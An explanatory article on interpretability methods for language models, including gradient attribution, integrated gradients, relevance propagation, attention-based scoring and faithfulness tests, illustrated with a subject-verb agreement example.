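# Explaining language model behaviour with gradient attribution, attention heads and feed-forward neurons

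## The parts of a language model and the kinds of explanation

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers design the network's layout and training, but training sets the numbers inside it, often billions of them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that result. Research on explaining model behaviour tries to identify some of these mechanisms. Gradient attribution estimates how much each input token or internal part mattered to a given output. Other work studies attention heads, which copy information from one place in the text to another, and feed-forward neurons, small units that respond to certain patterns and raise or lower the scores of certain tokens.

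Subject-verb agreement in English is a convenient test case because the rule is simple and the right answer is undisputed. After "The secretaries near the cars", the verb should be "have", not "has", because its form depends on the head of the subject, "secretaries". A network has to ignore any noun in between, as *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016) explains. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) calls a distracting noun, such as "cars" here, an "attractor". *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gives this sentence as an example of the task, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reuses it, so published results exist for sentences of exactly this form.

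### From tokens to the residual stream

Most large language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers with the same structure. A tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens: The, secretaries, near, the, cars. Some tokenizers would split a long word in two, so Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) built the test sentences for *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* only from nouns and verbs that are single tokens. The model then looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers). In pythia-1b, a small open model that Yao and colleagues studied, each embedding has 2,048 entries.

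From here on the model keeps one running vector at each token position, the residual stream. Each layer (pythia-1b has 16) contains an attention part and a feed-forward part, and both read from the stream and add to it. Arora and colleagues write the update at layer *i* as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where *a* is the attention output, *m* is the feed-forward output and r(0) is the embedding. Nothing overwrites the stream; a part can remove earlier material only by adding its opposite. The final vector is therefore a sum of contributions, which makes it reasonable to ask how large any one contribution was. The answer is less tidy than simple addition suggests, since what a late layer adds depends on what the early layers put there.

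Only attention moves information between positions. In the running sentence, the model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, which starts out as the embedding of "cars", so any information about the secretaries has to come through attention. An attention head working at "cars" computes a weight for each of the five tokens up to and including "cars". These weights sum to one and form the head's attention pattern. If the weights were 0.05, 0.80, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.08 (invented numbers), the head would build a blend drawn mostly from the vector at "secretaries" and add a transformed version of it to the stream at "cars". Each layer of pythia-1b has eight heads.

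Yao and colleagues split the agreement task into three steps: store whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information to the position where the model makes its prediction, and favour the matching verb form. Only the second step strictly requires attention. The other two can happen at a single position, which is where feed-forward layers operate.

### What one feed-forward neuron computes

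A feed-forward layer, often called an MLP, processes each position separately. It consists of many parallel neurons, and pythia-1b has 8,192 of them per layer. In most current models these neurons are gated. The usual version is SwiGLU, which *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) describes as a common design in decoder-only models, which produce text from left to right. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined twelve models from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Gemma families. All use SwiGLU except the Gemma models, which use a closely related design.

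A gated neuron has three vectors that stay fixed after training: w_gate, w_up and w_out. Let *x* be the residual-stream vector at the current position after a rescaling step. The neuron then computes

gate = w_gate · x

up = w_up · x

activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(g) = g × sigmoid(g)

and adds activation × w_out to the stream. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and sums the results, giving a large number when they point the same way. The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so SiLU returns nearly the whole of a large positive gate value and nearly nothing for a strongly negative one. Some invented inputs show the behaviour:

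| gate | SiLU(gate) | up | activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.76 | 1.5 | 2.64 |
| 2.0 | 1.76 | −1.5 | −2.64 |
| −0.5 | −0.19 | 1.5 | −0.28 |
| −6.0 | −0.01 | 1.5 | −0.02 |

The text can change how much of w_out a neuron adds, and whether it adds or subtracts it, but the direction of w_out is fixed. Negative activations deserve as much attention as positive ones. Arora and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B whose activation goes negative on plural English subjects such as "they". *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) counts a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive, a definition that fits older, ungated neurons better. An ungated neuron has one input vector instead of two and passes the dot product through a single curve. Pythia-1b has ungated neurons, so findings about them may not apply unchanged to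 Llama. A neuron of either kind may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

### The number to explain

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "cars" by one more matrix, which yields a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. An explanation needs a single number as its target. The logit of "have" minus the logit of "has" is a better target than the logit of "have" alone, because the subtraction cancels the effect of any part of the network that raises the logits of all verbs equally. The difference also equals the natural logarithm of p(have) / p(has), since the term that turns logits into probabilities is the same for both words. With invented logits of 15 and 12, the difference would be 3, and "have" would be about 20 times as probable as "has".

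One sentence is still not enough, because both nouns in "The secretaries near the cars" are plural, and a model that simply copied the number of the nearest noun would also produce "have". With "The secretary near the cars", the logit difference should turn negative, in favour of "has", whereas the noun-copying model would still favour "have". Because only the subject's number changes between the two sentences, any difference in the model's internal activations must also come from that change. Marks et al. and Arora et al. both use pairs of this kind, though the example published by Marks et al. subtracts the logit of "have" from that of "has", which reverses the sign.

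Real models mostly pass this test. Yao and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred the right verb in both sentences. On that measure, the fully trained pythia-1b scored 94.8% on sentences with a prepositional phrase in the middle. The log probability of the right verb was on average 3.48 higher than that of the wrong one, which corresponds to odds of roughly 32 to 1. The errors came from sentences whose attractor had the opposite number to the subject, as in "The secretary near the cars", which suggests that the nearest noun still has some influence on which verb the model prefers.

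### Gradients

A gradient is the change in one number per small change in another. Suppose a neuron's activation rises slightly while everything else about the input stays the same (invented numbers):

activation 2.00 → logit difference 3.000

activation 2.01 → logit difference 3.004

The gradient is 0.004 / 0.01 = 0.4. The same definition works for an entry in a token's embedding, and Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, describe the size of the gradient there as the sensitivity of the output to that input. A procedure that works backwards from the output through the layers computes the gradients for all the entries in one pass, without nudging each number in turn. The method is popular mainly because this takes little computation.

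A gradient describes only the effect of small changes around the current value, so it can misestimate the effect of a large one. In the gated neuron, for example, the slope of SiLU at a gate value of 2.0 is about 1.09. A straight-line estimate therefore predicts that lowering the gate to zero would reduce SiLU by 2.18, but the true reduction is 1.76. The estimate is about a quarter too large, even before accounting for any nonlinearity in later layers.

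### Local and global explanation

A local explanation accounts for one output on one input, while a global explanation accounts for what the model, or a part of it, does across inputs. Sharkey and colleagues associate local attribution methods with the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?" and work on mechanisms with the question "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" For the running sentence, the local question is why the model preferred "have" after these five tokens, and a score for each token would be an answer. The global question is how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and an answer has to hold for sentences about farmers and keys as well as secretaries.

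Surveys of the field differ on which methods count as local explanation and which as global. Zhao and colleagues put attention-based explanation under local methods and the analysis of neuron activations under global ones. Luo and Specia (2024), in *From Understanding to Utilization*, class the study of attention and feed-forward layers as local, but their global category includes mechanistic interpretability, which they describe as the examination of individual neurons and their connections. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, likewise place feed-forward layers under local explanation and neuron activations under global. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that no single taxonomy prevails.

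The terms "local" and "global" apply to claims about a model, and confusion arises when they are used to sort tools. An attention head's pattern on "The secretaries near the cars" is local evidence, while a statement about what that head does over thousands of sentences is global, even though both use the same tool. Much of the research on agreement falls between the two. Yao and colleagues searched for the relevant parts of a model with 400 sentence pairs from one template, then checked the result on other sentence structures and on Wikipedia text. That supports a claim about English subject-verb agreement in one model, which is wider than a claim about one output and much narrower than a claim about the model's behaviour in general.

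### Plausibility, faithfulness and three grades of evidence

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it matches what the model computes. "The model chose 'have' because 'secretaries' is plural" is plausible to anyone who knows English, but it would be false if the model simply matched the verb to the nearest noun. Feldhus and Kopf report that explanations that language models write in ordinary prose are more plausible than other kinds, but are not guaranteed to be faithful.

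An automatic description can also lead a reader to dismiss a relevant neuron. Among the neurons that Arora and colleagues list for this task in Llama 3.1 8B, the one with the highest score at the last token has an automatic description about occurrences of "it" and "may", which looks like noise. When they inspected the texts that activate it most, they found that it responds to the English pronoun "it" at one extreme and to various Russian nouns and pronouns at the other. They interpreted it as a neuron for singular nouns and third-person pronouns.

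How far we can trust an explanation to be faithful depends on the evidence behind it. The weakest kind is observation, such as seeing that a neuron is active on "secretaries", or that an attention head at "cars" puts most of its weight on "secretaries". Arora and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 17 that responds to plural nouns in several languages. This is only suggestive, because the neuron's output vector might not affect the choice between "have" and "has", or a later layer might cancel its effect. Attention patterns have the same weakness, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that studying them can often mislead.

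A gradient estimate is stronger because it ties the part to the chosen output. The recipe multiplies the gradient by the size of the change one has in mind:

estimated effect = gradient × (new activation − current activation)

For the invented neuron above, setting the activation from 2.00 to zero gives 0.4 × (0 − 2.00) = −0.8, so by this estimate the neuron accounts for 0.8 of the logit difference of 3. A more refined version of this calculation gives the layer-17 neuron a score of 0.112 at the subject noun, where it ranks second. Marks and colleagues compared simple estimates like the first one with measured effects for learned features, which are directions in a network's activations that a second model identifies. The estimates were accurate for most of the network but too low in the first feed-forward layer and the early residual stream.

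The strongest grade is intervention, which means changing the part and running the model again:

measured effect = logit difference after the change − original logit difference

The change may be an ablation, which replaces the activation with zero or an average, or activation patching, which inserts the value from another input such as the contrasting sentence. Yao and colleagues call their gradient scores a "hypothesis generator" and rely on interventions to confirm them. In pythia-1b they found 18 neurons and one attention head. Giving these parts the activations they have on the partner sentence moved the verb preference 83% of the way to that sentence's preference. This circuit is not the whole mechanism, because Yao and colleagues point out that a second head and neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal. The layer-17 neuron in Llama has weaker support, because Arora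 and colleagues tested their agreement neurons by ablating them in groups, so the evidence for any single neuron is still its estimate.

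## Attributing an output to input tokens with gradients

Input attribution gives every token in a text a score for how much it contributed to one chosen output number. "The secretaries near the cars" gets five scores. If the model follows English grammar, "secretaries" should score highest, and a high score for "cars" would suggest that the model partly relies on the wrong noun. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, recommends using these scores for debugging. When a model produces "The key to the cabinets are", for example, a high score for "cabinets" identifies the distraction. The scores don't show what the layers between input and output did with the tokens.

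### Choosing the number to explain

The choice of target changes what the scores mean. Take a method whose scores add up to the target, and suppose again that the logits of "have" and "has" are 15 and 12. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Token | Logit of "have" | Logit of "has" | "have" minus "has" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| secretaries | 6.5 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| near | 3.0 | 3.1 | −0.1 |
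| the | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| cars | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 15.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |

When the target is the logit of "have", "near" gets almost half the score of "secretaries". Using the logit difference as the target cancels nearly all of the score for "near". The last column is the second minus the third, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. Anyone who has scores for both output words can therefore compute the contrast without running the model again.

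Some software explains the log-probability of a token instead. Its gradient is

gradient of log p(have) = gradient of logit(have) − Σ p(v) × gradient of logit(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. This target compares "have" with everything else the model rates as likely. After "The secretaries near the cars" the main rival may well be "are", which is also plural. The plural form of "secretaries" would then largely cancel out, and the scores would mostly reflect why the model expects "have" and not "are". The formula has another awkward consequence. As p(have) approaches 1, the two terms approach each other, so all the scores shrink towards zero just when the model is most certain.

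The attribution library Captum uses log-probabilities for gradient methods and lets the user choose between probability and log-probability for methods that alter the input (documented in *LLM Attribution Classes*). Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, use the logit of the next token. The same method can therefore give different scores for the same sentence, depending on which of these quantities it is applied to.

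### Plain gradients and gradient × input

One forward pass and one backward pass give a gradient for every entry of every token's embedding. In pythia-1b this is 2,048 numbers per token, which the user has to reduce to a single number.

The plain gradient method, or saliency, scores each token by the size of its gradient vector, for instance its Euclidean length. This score is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a token that favours "have" from one that favours "has". It also does not account for the embedding itself, so a token can score highly because the output is sensitive to some change in its embedding, even if the actual embedding contributes little in that direction.

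Gradient × input multiplies each entry of the embedding by its gradient and adds up the products:

score(t) = Σ x(t, d) × ∂f/∂x(t, d)

where f is the target, t is the token and d runs over the entries of its embedding. Two invented tokens with two-entry embeddings show how far the methods can diverge:

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Length of gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| secretaries | (2, −1) | (0.5, −0.3) | 0.58 | 1.3 |
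| cars | (1, 2) | (0.4, −0.1) | 0.41 | 0.2 |

By the first measure, "cars" matters about 70% as much as "secretaries", and by the second, about 15%. The second measure, gradient × input, has a clearer meaning: it is a linear estimate of how much the target would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people ordinarily inspect a linear model's prediction by multiplying coefficients by feature values. Gradient × input extends this practice to networks. If the tokenizer has split a word into pieces, adding their scores gives a score for the word.

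Huang and Chan timed both methods at 0.63 seconds per film review on Llama 3.1 8B. Both are fast, but they rely on the slope at a single point, which may have little to do with how the output reached its current value.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and after that it stays flat. At x = 2 the function has saturated, so the gradient is 0 and gradient × input is 2 × 0 = 0, even though x alone raised the output from 0 to 1. The same could happen in a language model with strong evidence for a plural subject. If the evidence is more than enough, weakening it slightly would barely change the output, so the gradient would be close to zero.

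Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, collects gradients along the whole route from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. For each entry i,

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫ ∂f/∂x(i) at the point x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1

In the example the baseline is 0, so the route runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

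In general, the scores of all entries add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called attribution completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since integrating the gradient along a path from x′ to x gives the total change in f. Adding the scores of a token's embedding entries gives one score for that token and leaves the total unchanged.

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at a finite number of steps, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. With five evenly spaced steps in the example, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, two of the gradients are 1 and the estimate is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. With 25 steps it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. They advise users to compare the sum with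 f(x) − f(x′) and add steps if the two disagree. Huang and Chan used 16 steps, for which Llama 3.1 8B needed 6.45 seconds per review, about ten times as long as for gradient × input. Sixteen steps is below the 20 to 300 range reported in 2017, so weak results for integrated gradients on large models may partly reflect too few steps.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. For example, the function min(x1, x2) returns the smaller of two numbers. With both baselines at 0 and an input of x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, the output is 1. Integrated gradients attributes all of it to x1, because x1 is the smaller number everywhere on the straight line between the baseline and the input. The Shapley method changes the inputs from their baselines to their actual values one at a time and averages each input's effect over all possible orders, which gives each input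 one half. Both results add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them is somewhat subjective. Such cases are common in language, because a phrase often has its meaning only when two words are both present.

The 2017 paper uses axioms to justify the straight line. Any method that accumulates gradients along a path satisfies completeness, but the paper claims that only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. It proves uniqueness from other sets of axioms, one of which combines completeness, linearity, symmetric monotonicity and a rule that irrelevant inputs score zero. These proofs show that integrated gradients is the only method with certain properties,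 but tests such as those in the next section are needed to judge whether those properties make it a good account of a language model.

### Choosing a baseline

Integrated gradients explains the difference between a model's output for an input and its output for a baseline, so the explanation depends on the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and carries no signal. They use a black picture for images and the all-zero embedding for text. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents a complete lack of importance. They acknowledge that an all-zero embedding, unlike a black picture, is not a valid input.

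The logit difference may not be zero at that baseline. If the model favoured "has" by 0.5 when every embedding was zero (an invented figure), the scores for the running sentence would add up to 3.5 instead of 3, with the extra 0.5 offsetting the model's default preference for "has". Bau Lab lists padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as alternatives, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. A padding token has a real embedding, unlike a zero vector. However, models often learn to ignore padding or never process it as ordinary text, so a row of padding tokens may be as unlike the model's usual input as a row of zeros.

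Using a contrasting sentence as the baseline lets us ask the most specific question. With "The secretary near the cars" as the baseline, four of the five tokens are unchanged, so their difference x − x′ is zero and so are their scores. By completeness, "secretaries" receives the whole change in the logit difference. This result is correct but uninformative, because two forward passes would give the same number without gradients. The method is more informative when several tokens change. With "The secretary near the car" as the baseline, integrated gradients assigns part of the change to the subject and part to the attractor, and a large share for "cars" would mean that the nearest noun has some influence on the output. Contrasting sentences are also useful for scoring neurons and heads, whose activations can differ at every position after the subject.

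These baselines all share a difficulty, because the straight line passes through points between the embeddings of actual words. For example, the vector halfway between the embeddings of "secretary" and "secretaries" belongs to no token, and the model never received it in training. The gradients there are real properties of the network, but they describe its behaviour on inputs that no text could produce. Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by bending the path to stay closer to word embeddings, though the path still has to cross the gaps between them. Bau Lab reports that it does better than the straight line on sentiment and question-answering tasks.

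### Relevance propagation and AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output value backwards through the network, dividing it at each step among that step's inputs, and doesn't need a path from a baseline. Ideally, the total stays the same throughout. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes this conservation principle as requiring the contributions in every layer to sum to the predicted logit.

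For a linear layer the division is proportional. If two inputs contribute 4 and −1 to a unit with the value 3, and the unit has a relevance of 3, they receive 4 and −1. If the unit has a relevance of only 1.5, they receive 2 and −0.5. A tiny constant, ε, keeps the division stable when a unit's value is close to zero. Transformers contain several operations for which this rule does not work, and Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive additional ones:

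| Operation | How relevance passes back |
|---|---|
| Curve with one input, such as SiLU | Unchanged |
| Product of two values | Half to each |
| Normalisation | Unchanged, with the divisor treated as a constant |
| Softmax, which turns scores into attention weights | By gradient × input, with any remainder left unassigned |

The rule for products corrects double counting. If g = 2 and u = 3, the output g × u is 6. The gradient is 3 with respect to g and 2 with respect to u, so multiplying each factor by its gradient gives both a score of 6. The scores add up to 12, twice the output, because each factor is credited with the whole product. Halving each score to 3 makes them add up to 6 again. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same split.

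Products of this kind occur in every gated neuron. The invented neuron from the first section, with a gate of 2.0, an up value of 1.5 and an activation of 2.64, gives:

| Method | Gate | Up | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3.27 | 2.64 | 5.91 |
| AttnLRP rules | 1.32 | 1.32 | 2.64 |
| Gate held constant | 0 | 2.64 | 2.64 |

The gradient × input attribution is more than twice the activation, partly because of double counting and partly because the straight-line approximation overestimates SiLU, as seen earlier. In a network with dozens of gated layers, this error can recur many times.

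Normalisation causes the opposite error. It divides a vector by its overall size, so doubling the input leaves the output unchanged. The slope along the direction of the input is therefore almost zero, and the gradient × input scores for the vector sum to almost zero, however large the output is. Achtibat and colleagues note that about 99% of the relevance disappears this way with commonly used settings. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) had already identified attention heads and normalisation as the main reasons for unreliable gradient explanations. It proposed treating the divisor and the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. This leaves the forward pass, and so the model's answer, unchanged.

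Freezing parts of the model when computing the gradient can make the token contributions add up almost exactly to the output. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze the normalisation divisors, attention weights and gates in models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Mistral and OLMo 2 families. For an input such as "The bridge out of Marin is the", multiplying the resulting gradient by the embeddings reproduced the model's final output vector with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision. The match holds only for the exact input used to compute the gradient, because even a slightly different input changes the attention weights and gates.

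An exact total does not show that the credit is divided correctly. In the table above, the gate receives no credit because it is held constant, although closing it would reduce the neuron's output to zero. Freezing the attention weights causes a similar omission. Suppose a head at "cars" attends to "secretaries" only because "near" marks the second noun as part of a phrase. The word "near" would then be essential to finding the subject, but it would get no credit for directing the head, because the calculation treats the attention weights as fixed. AttnLRP sends half of the relevance back through the attention weights, so "near" can receive some. This makes the total less exact, because the softmax rule leaves a remainder, as do the constant terms that some models add in their linear layers.

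The half rule can give different scores to two networks that always produce the same outputs. A good attribution method should give them the same scores, a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. They showed that early versions of LRP violate it, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP's product rules do too. For example, if a network computes (2 × 3) × 1, repeated halving gives the factors scores of 1.5, 1.5 and 3. If it computes 2 × (3 × 1), the scores are 3, 1.5 and 1.5, even though the output is 6 both times. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives each factor a score of 2 in both versions.

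*Revisiting LRP* adds that earlier rules for transformers leave out positional encoding, the part of the model that represents word order. This omission breaks conservation and loses the relevance of position and structure, which could matter for tasks such as finding the subject of a sentence.

AttnLRP needs about as much computation as an ordinary gradient because all its rules can be written as changes to the backward pass. In the notation of *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), the relevance is the input multiplied by a modified gradient. A token's score is again the sum over its embedding entries. Achtibat and colleagues compare this with methods that remove one token at a time, which need more computation as the text gets longer. In their own tests on Llama 2 and Mixtral, AttnLRP also gave more faithful scores than gradient × input and integrated gradients. Compared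 with integrated gradients, AttnLRP is faster and never feeds the model impossible inputs, but its scores depend on how the network is implemented.

### Combining gradients with attention weights

Grad-ELLM, the method that Huang and Chan introduce, starts from the attention layer instead of the embeddings. Each entry of the blend that a head builds at the last position has a gradient, which measures how strongly the entry affects the target logit. Grad-ELLM multiplies this gradient by what each token contributes to the blend:

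score(i) = ReLU( Σ w(c) × λ(i) × v(i, c) )

Here v(i, c) is entry c of the value vector that the head takes from token i, λ(i) is the attention weight on that token, and w(c) is the gradient of the logit with respect to entry c of the attention output. The attention weight is the same whether the word being explained is "have" or "has", but the gradient depends on which word's logit is used.

The weights λ are not the model's actual attention weights. Softmax exaggerates differences, so a head typically puts nearly all its weight on a few tokens. Huang and Chan go back to the similarity scores from which softmax computes the weights and rescale these to run from 0 to 1. Applied to the invented attention pattern from the first section, the change looks like this:

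| Token | Attention weight | Rescaled weight |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| secretaries | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| near | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| the | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| cars | 0.08 | 0.38 |

The weight of "cars" rises from a tenth of that of "secretaries" to more than a third. Huang and Chan want this effect because it brings out tokens that resemble the attended one and may hold similar information. But it also gives tokens credit for information that the head barely moved. The ReLU removes negative scores, so a token that pushed the model away from its answer gets the same score as one that did nothing. The scores need not add up to the logit, so Grad-ELLM is best understood as a ranking of evidence for the output.

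The method adds up scores from several layers, and Huang and Chan chose the number of layers, from 1 to 32, that performed best for each model and dataset. Scores from later layers are also harder to attribute to input words, because earlier attention layers have moved information between positions. The vector at "near" may contain a good deal about the secretaries, so a high score at that position would not mean that the word "near" mattered.

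Grad-ELLM's main practical advantage is speed. It took 0.32 seconds per review on Llama 3.1 8B, half the time of gradient × input. Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token representation at a time, took 45.2 seconds. In Huang and Chan's comparison, Grad-ELLM ranked first on average on one measure of faithfulness, and no method clearly led on the other.

### Scoring a long answer

A model writes an answer one token at a time, so a 200-token answer involves 200 predictions, each with its own target. The most detailed explanation scores the input tokens separately for each prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a system that translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, and found that "und" was attributed mostly to "and" and "morgen" mostly to "morning". Explaining a 200-token answer this way with 20-step integrated gradients would take 4,000 forward and backward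 passes.

A single backward pass can give each prompt token one score for the whole answer. The answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so for a 200-token answer, one backward pass from that sum gives the same gradients as running 200 separate passes and adding their gradients. Captum returns scores for the whole sequence as well as for each generated token.

Adding up direct influences misses the prompt's indirect influence when the answer contains reasoning. Each prediction depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far, but the gradient treats the earlier output as fixed. Suppose the model works out a subtotal from figures in the prompt and then uses it in the final answer. The final answer depends mainly on the subtotal, so the sentence that supplied the figures may have hardly any direct influence, and a simple sum would make it look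 unimportant.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method they call CAGE. It scores every generated piece of text against all the text before it, including earlier parts of the answer. It then sets negative scores to zero and divides each set of scores by its total, so that the influences on any piece add up to 1. The results form a graph with links from earlier text to later text. (Researchers who trace a model's internal parts also speak of attribution graphs, but theirs connect neurons or learned features.) If A is the table of direct influences and I is the identity matrix, the total influence along all routes is

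Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where A² covers routes with one intermediate stop, A³ routes with two, and so on. An invented case has two prompt sentences, one reasoning sentence and an answer:

| Influence of | On the reasoning sentence | On the answer, directly | On the answer, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt sentence 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 |
| Prompt sentence 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27 |
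| Reasoning sentence | – | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The second prompt sentence has twice as much direct influence on the output as the first. When the graph also includes influence through the reasoning, the first sentence has nearly three times as much total influence as the second.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion, using five methods to produce the underlying scores. They scored whole sentences, and for gradient scores they averaged over the tokens in each pair of sentences. Averaging keeps long sentences from scoring higher just because they are long, but the scores lose completeness. They used three datasets. In Facts, the model repeats three of nine claims from Wikipedia. Math consists of word problems with the filler "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the relevant ones. MorehopQA contains multi-step questions,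 such as one that requires identifying a film's director and then counting letters in her first name.

For Math, Walker and Ewetz knew which sentences were relevant, and measured what fraction of them received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. A perfect result is 1. The table shows integrated gradients and a method that replaces one sentence at a time:

| Scores | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B |
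|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, simple sum | 0.551 | 0.160 | 0.382 | 0.582 |
| Integrated gradients, CAGE | 0.635 | 0.151 | 0.414 | 0.580 |
| Sentence replacement, simple sum | 0.237 | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.230 |
| Sentence replacement, CAGE | 0.420 | 0.437 | 0.442 | 0.425 |

Across all five scoring methods, CAGE improved the measure in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. Most of that gain came from methods that replace text. All three failures involved integrated gradients, either alone or multiplied by attention weights, and CAGE's improvements to these scores were usually small. The measure also assumes that a model should draw about equally on every relevant sentence, but the model may not solve the problem that way. CAGE beat the simple sum on all three datasets in every test that deleted the highest-scoring sentences from the prompt, though sometimes by a very small margin.

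Readers can also infer too much from the graph. In one Facts example, CAGE gave credit to a claim that the model had already listed, even though the explanation concerned the two claims after it. Walker and Ewetz interpret this as the model tracking what it had used to avoid repeating it. A simpler possibility is that the claim got credit because CAGE traces any influence of the earlier output on the later output back to the claim the model copied, whatever the reason for that influence.

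Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as a structured abstraction rather than a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation. Discarding negative scores hides cases where one statement counts against another. When Walker and Ewetz kept the negative scores and skipped the division, signs flipped repeatedly along the routes and some values exploded, so the restriction is hard to avoid in this design.

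### Software

Python libraries, including Captum and Inseq, cover most of these methods. Captum handles gradient methods and methods that alter the input. Inseq specialises in text generation. According to Bau Lab, Inseq's methods include saliency, gradient × input, integrated gradients and discretised integrated gradients, and it supports models such as GPT-2, Llama and T5. Huang and Chan used Inseq to run the methods they compared with Grad-ELLM.

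LXT implements AttnLRP by replacing parts of a model's code so that an ordinary backward pass follows the relevance rules. LXT's package description warns that scores for Qwen 3 lean towards the first token, and recommends contrastive targets, such as a logit difference, for GPT-2. The LXT documentation describes LRP as a patented technology that is free only for personal and scientific purposes. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which applies relevance rules to the record of operations that a deep-learning library keeps for computing gradients, so it does not need to be adapted to each type of model.

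## Checking whether token scores are faithful

Captum or Inseq can produce several sets of scores for "The secretaries near the cars", and the sets may disagree. A set can look plausible without being faithful, so researchers test scores indirectly. They alter the text and measure whether the output changes as the scores imply, or they build a case where they already know what the model must have used.

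### Deletion and retention

The deletion test removes the highest-scoring tokens and measures how far the output moves. If the scores are faithful, it should move a long way. The retention test removes all the other tokens, and then the output should stay roughly where it was. Many papers use the names comprehensiveness and sufficiency for these measures. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which applies both to several recent models, removes a token by replacing its embedding with zeros, then records the probability of the correct next token. On the running sentence the results might look like this (invented numbers):

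| Text the model receives | "have" minus "has" |
|---|---|
| The secretaries near the cars | 3.0 |
| The (blank) near the cars | 1.6 |
| (blank) secretaries (blank) (blank) (blank) | 2.2 |

Deleting "secretaries" lowers the logit difference by 1.4, less than half of the total. The word may have mattered less than its score implied, or "cars", which is also plural, may have had a similar effect once the subject was gone. Deleting a word that was decisive in the original sentence can have only a small effect when something else in the text can replace it.

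A model can also fill in deleted information from memory. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) ran deletion tests on generated biographies and found that removing sentences had a limited effect for every method, because models can write plausible text from what they learned in training.

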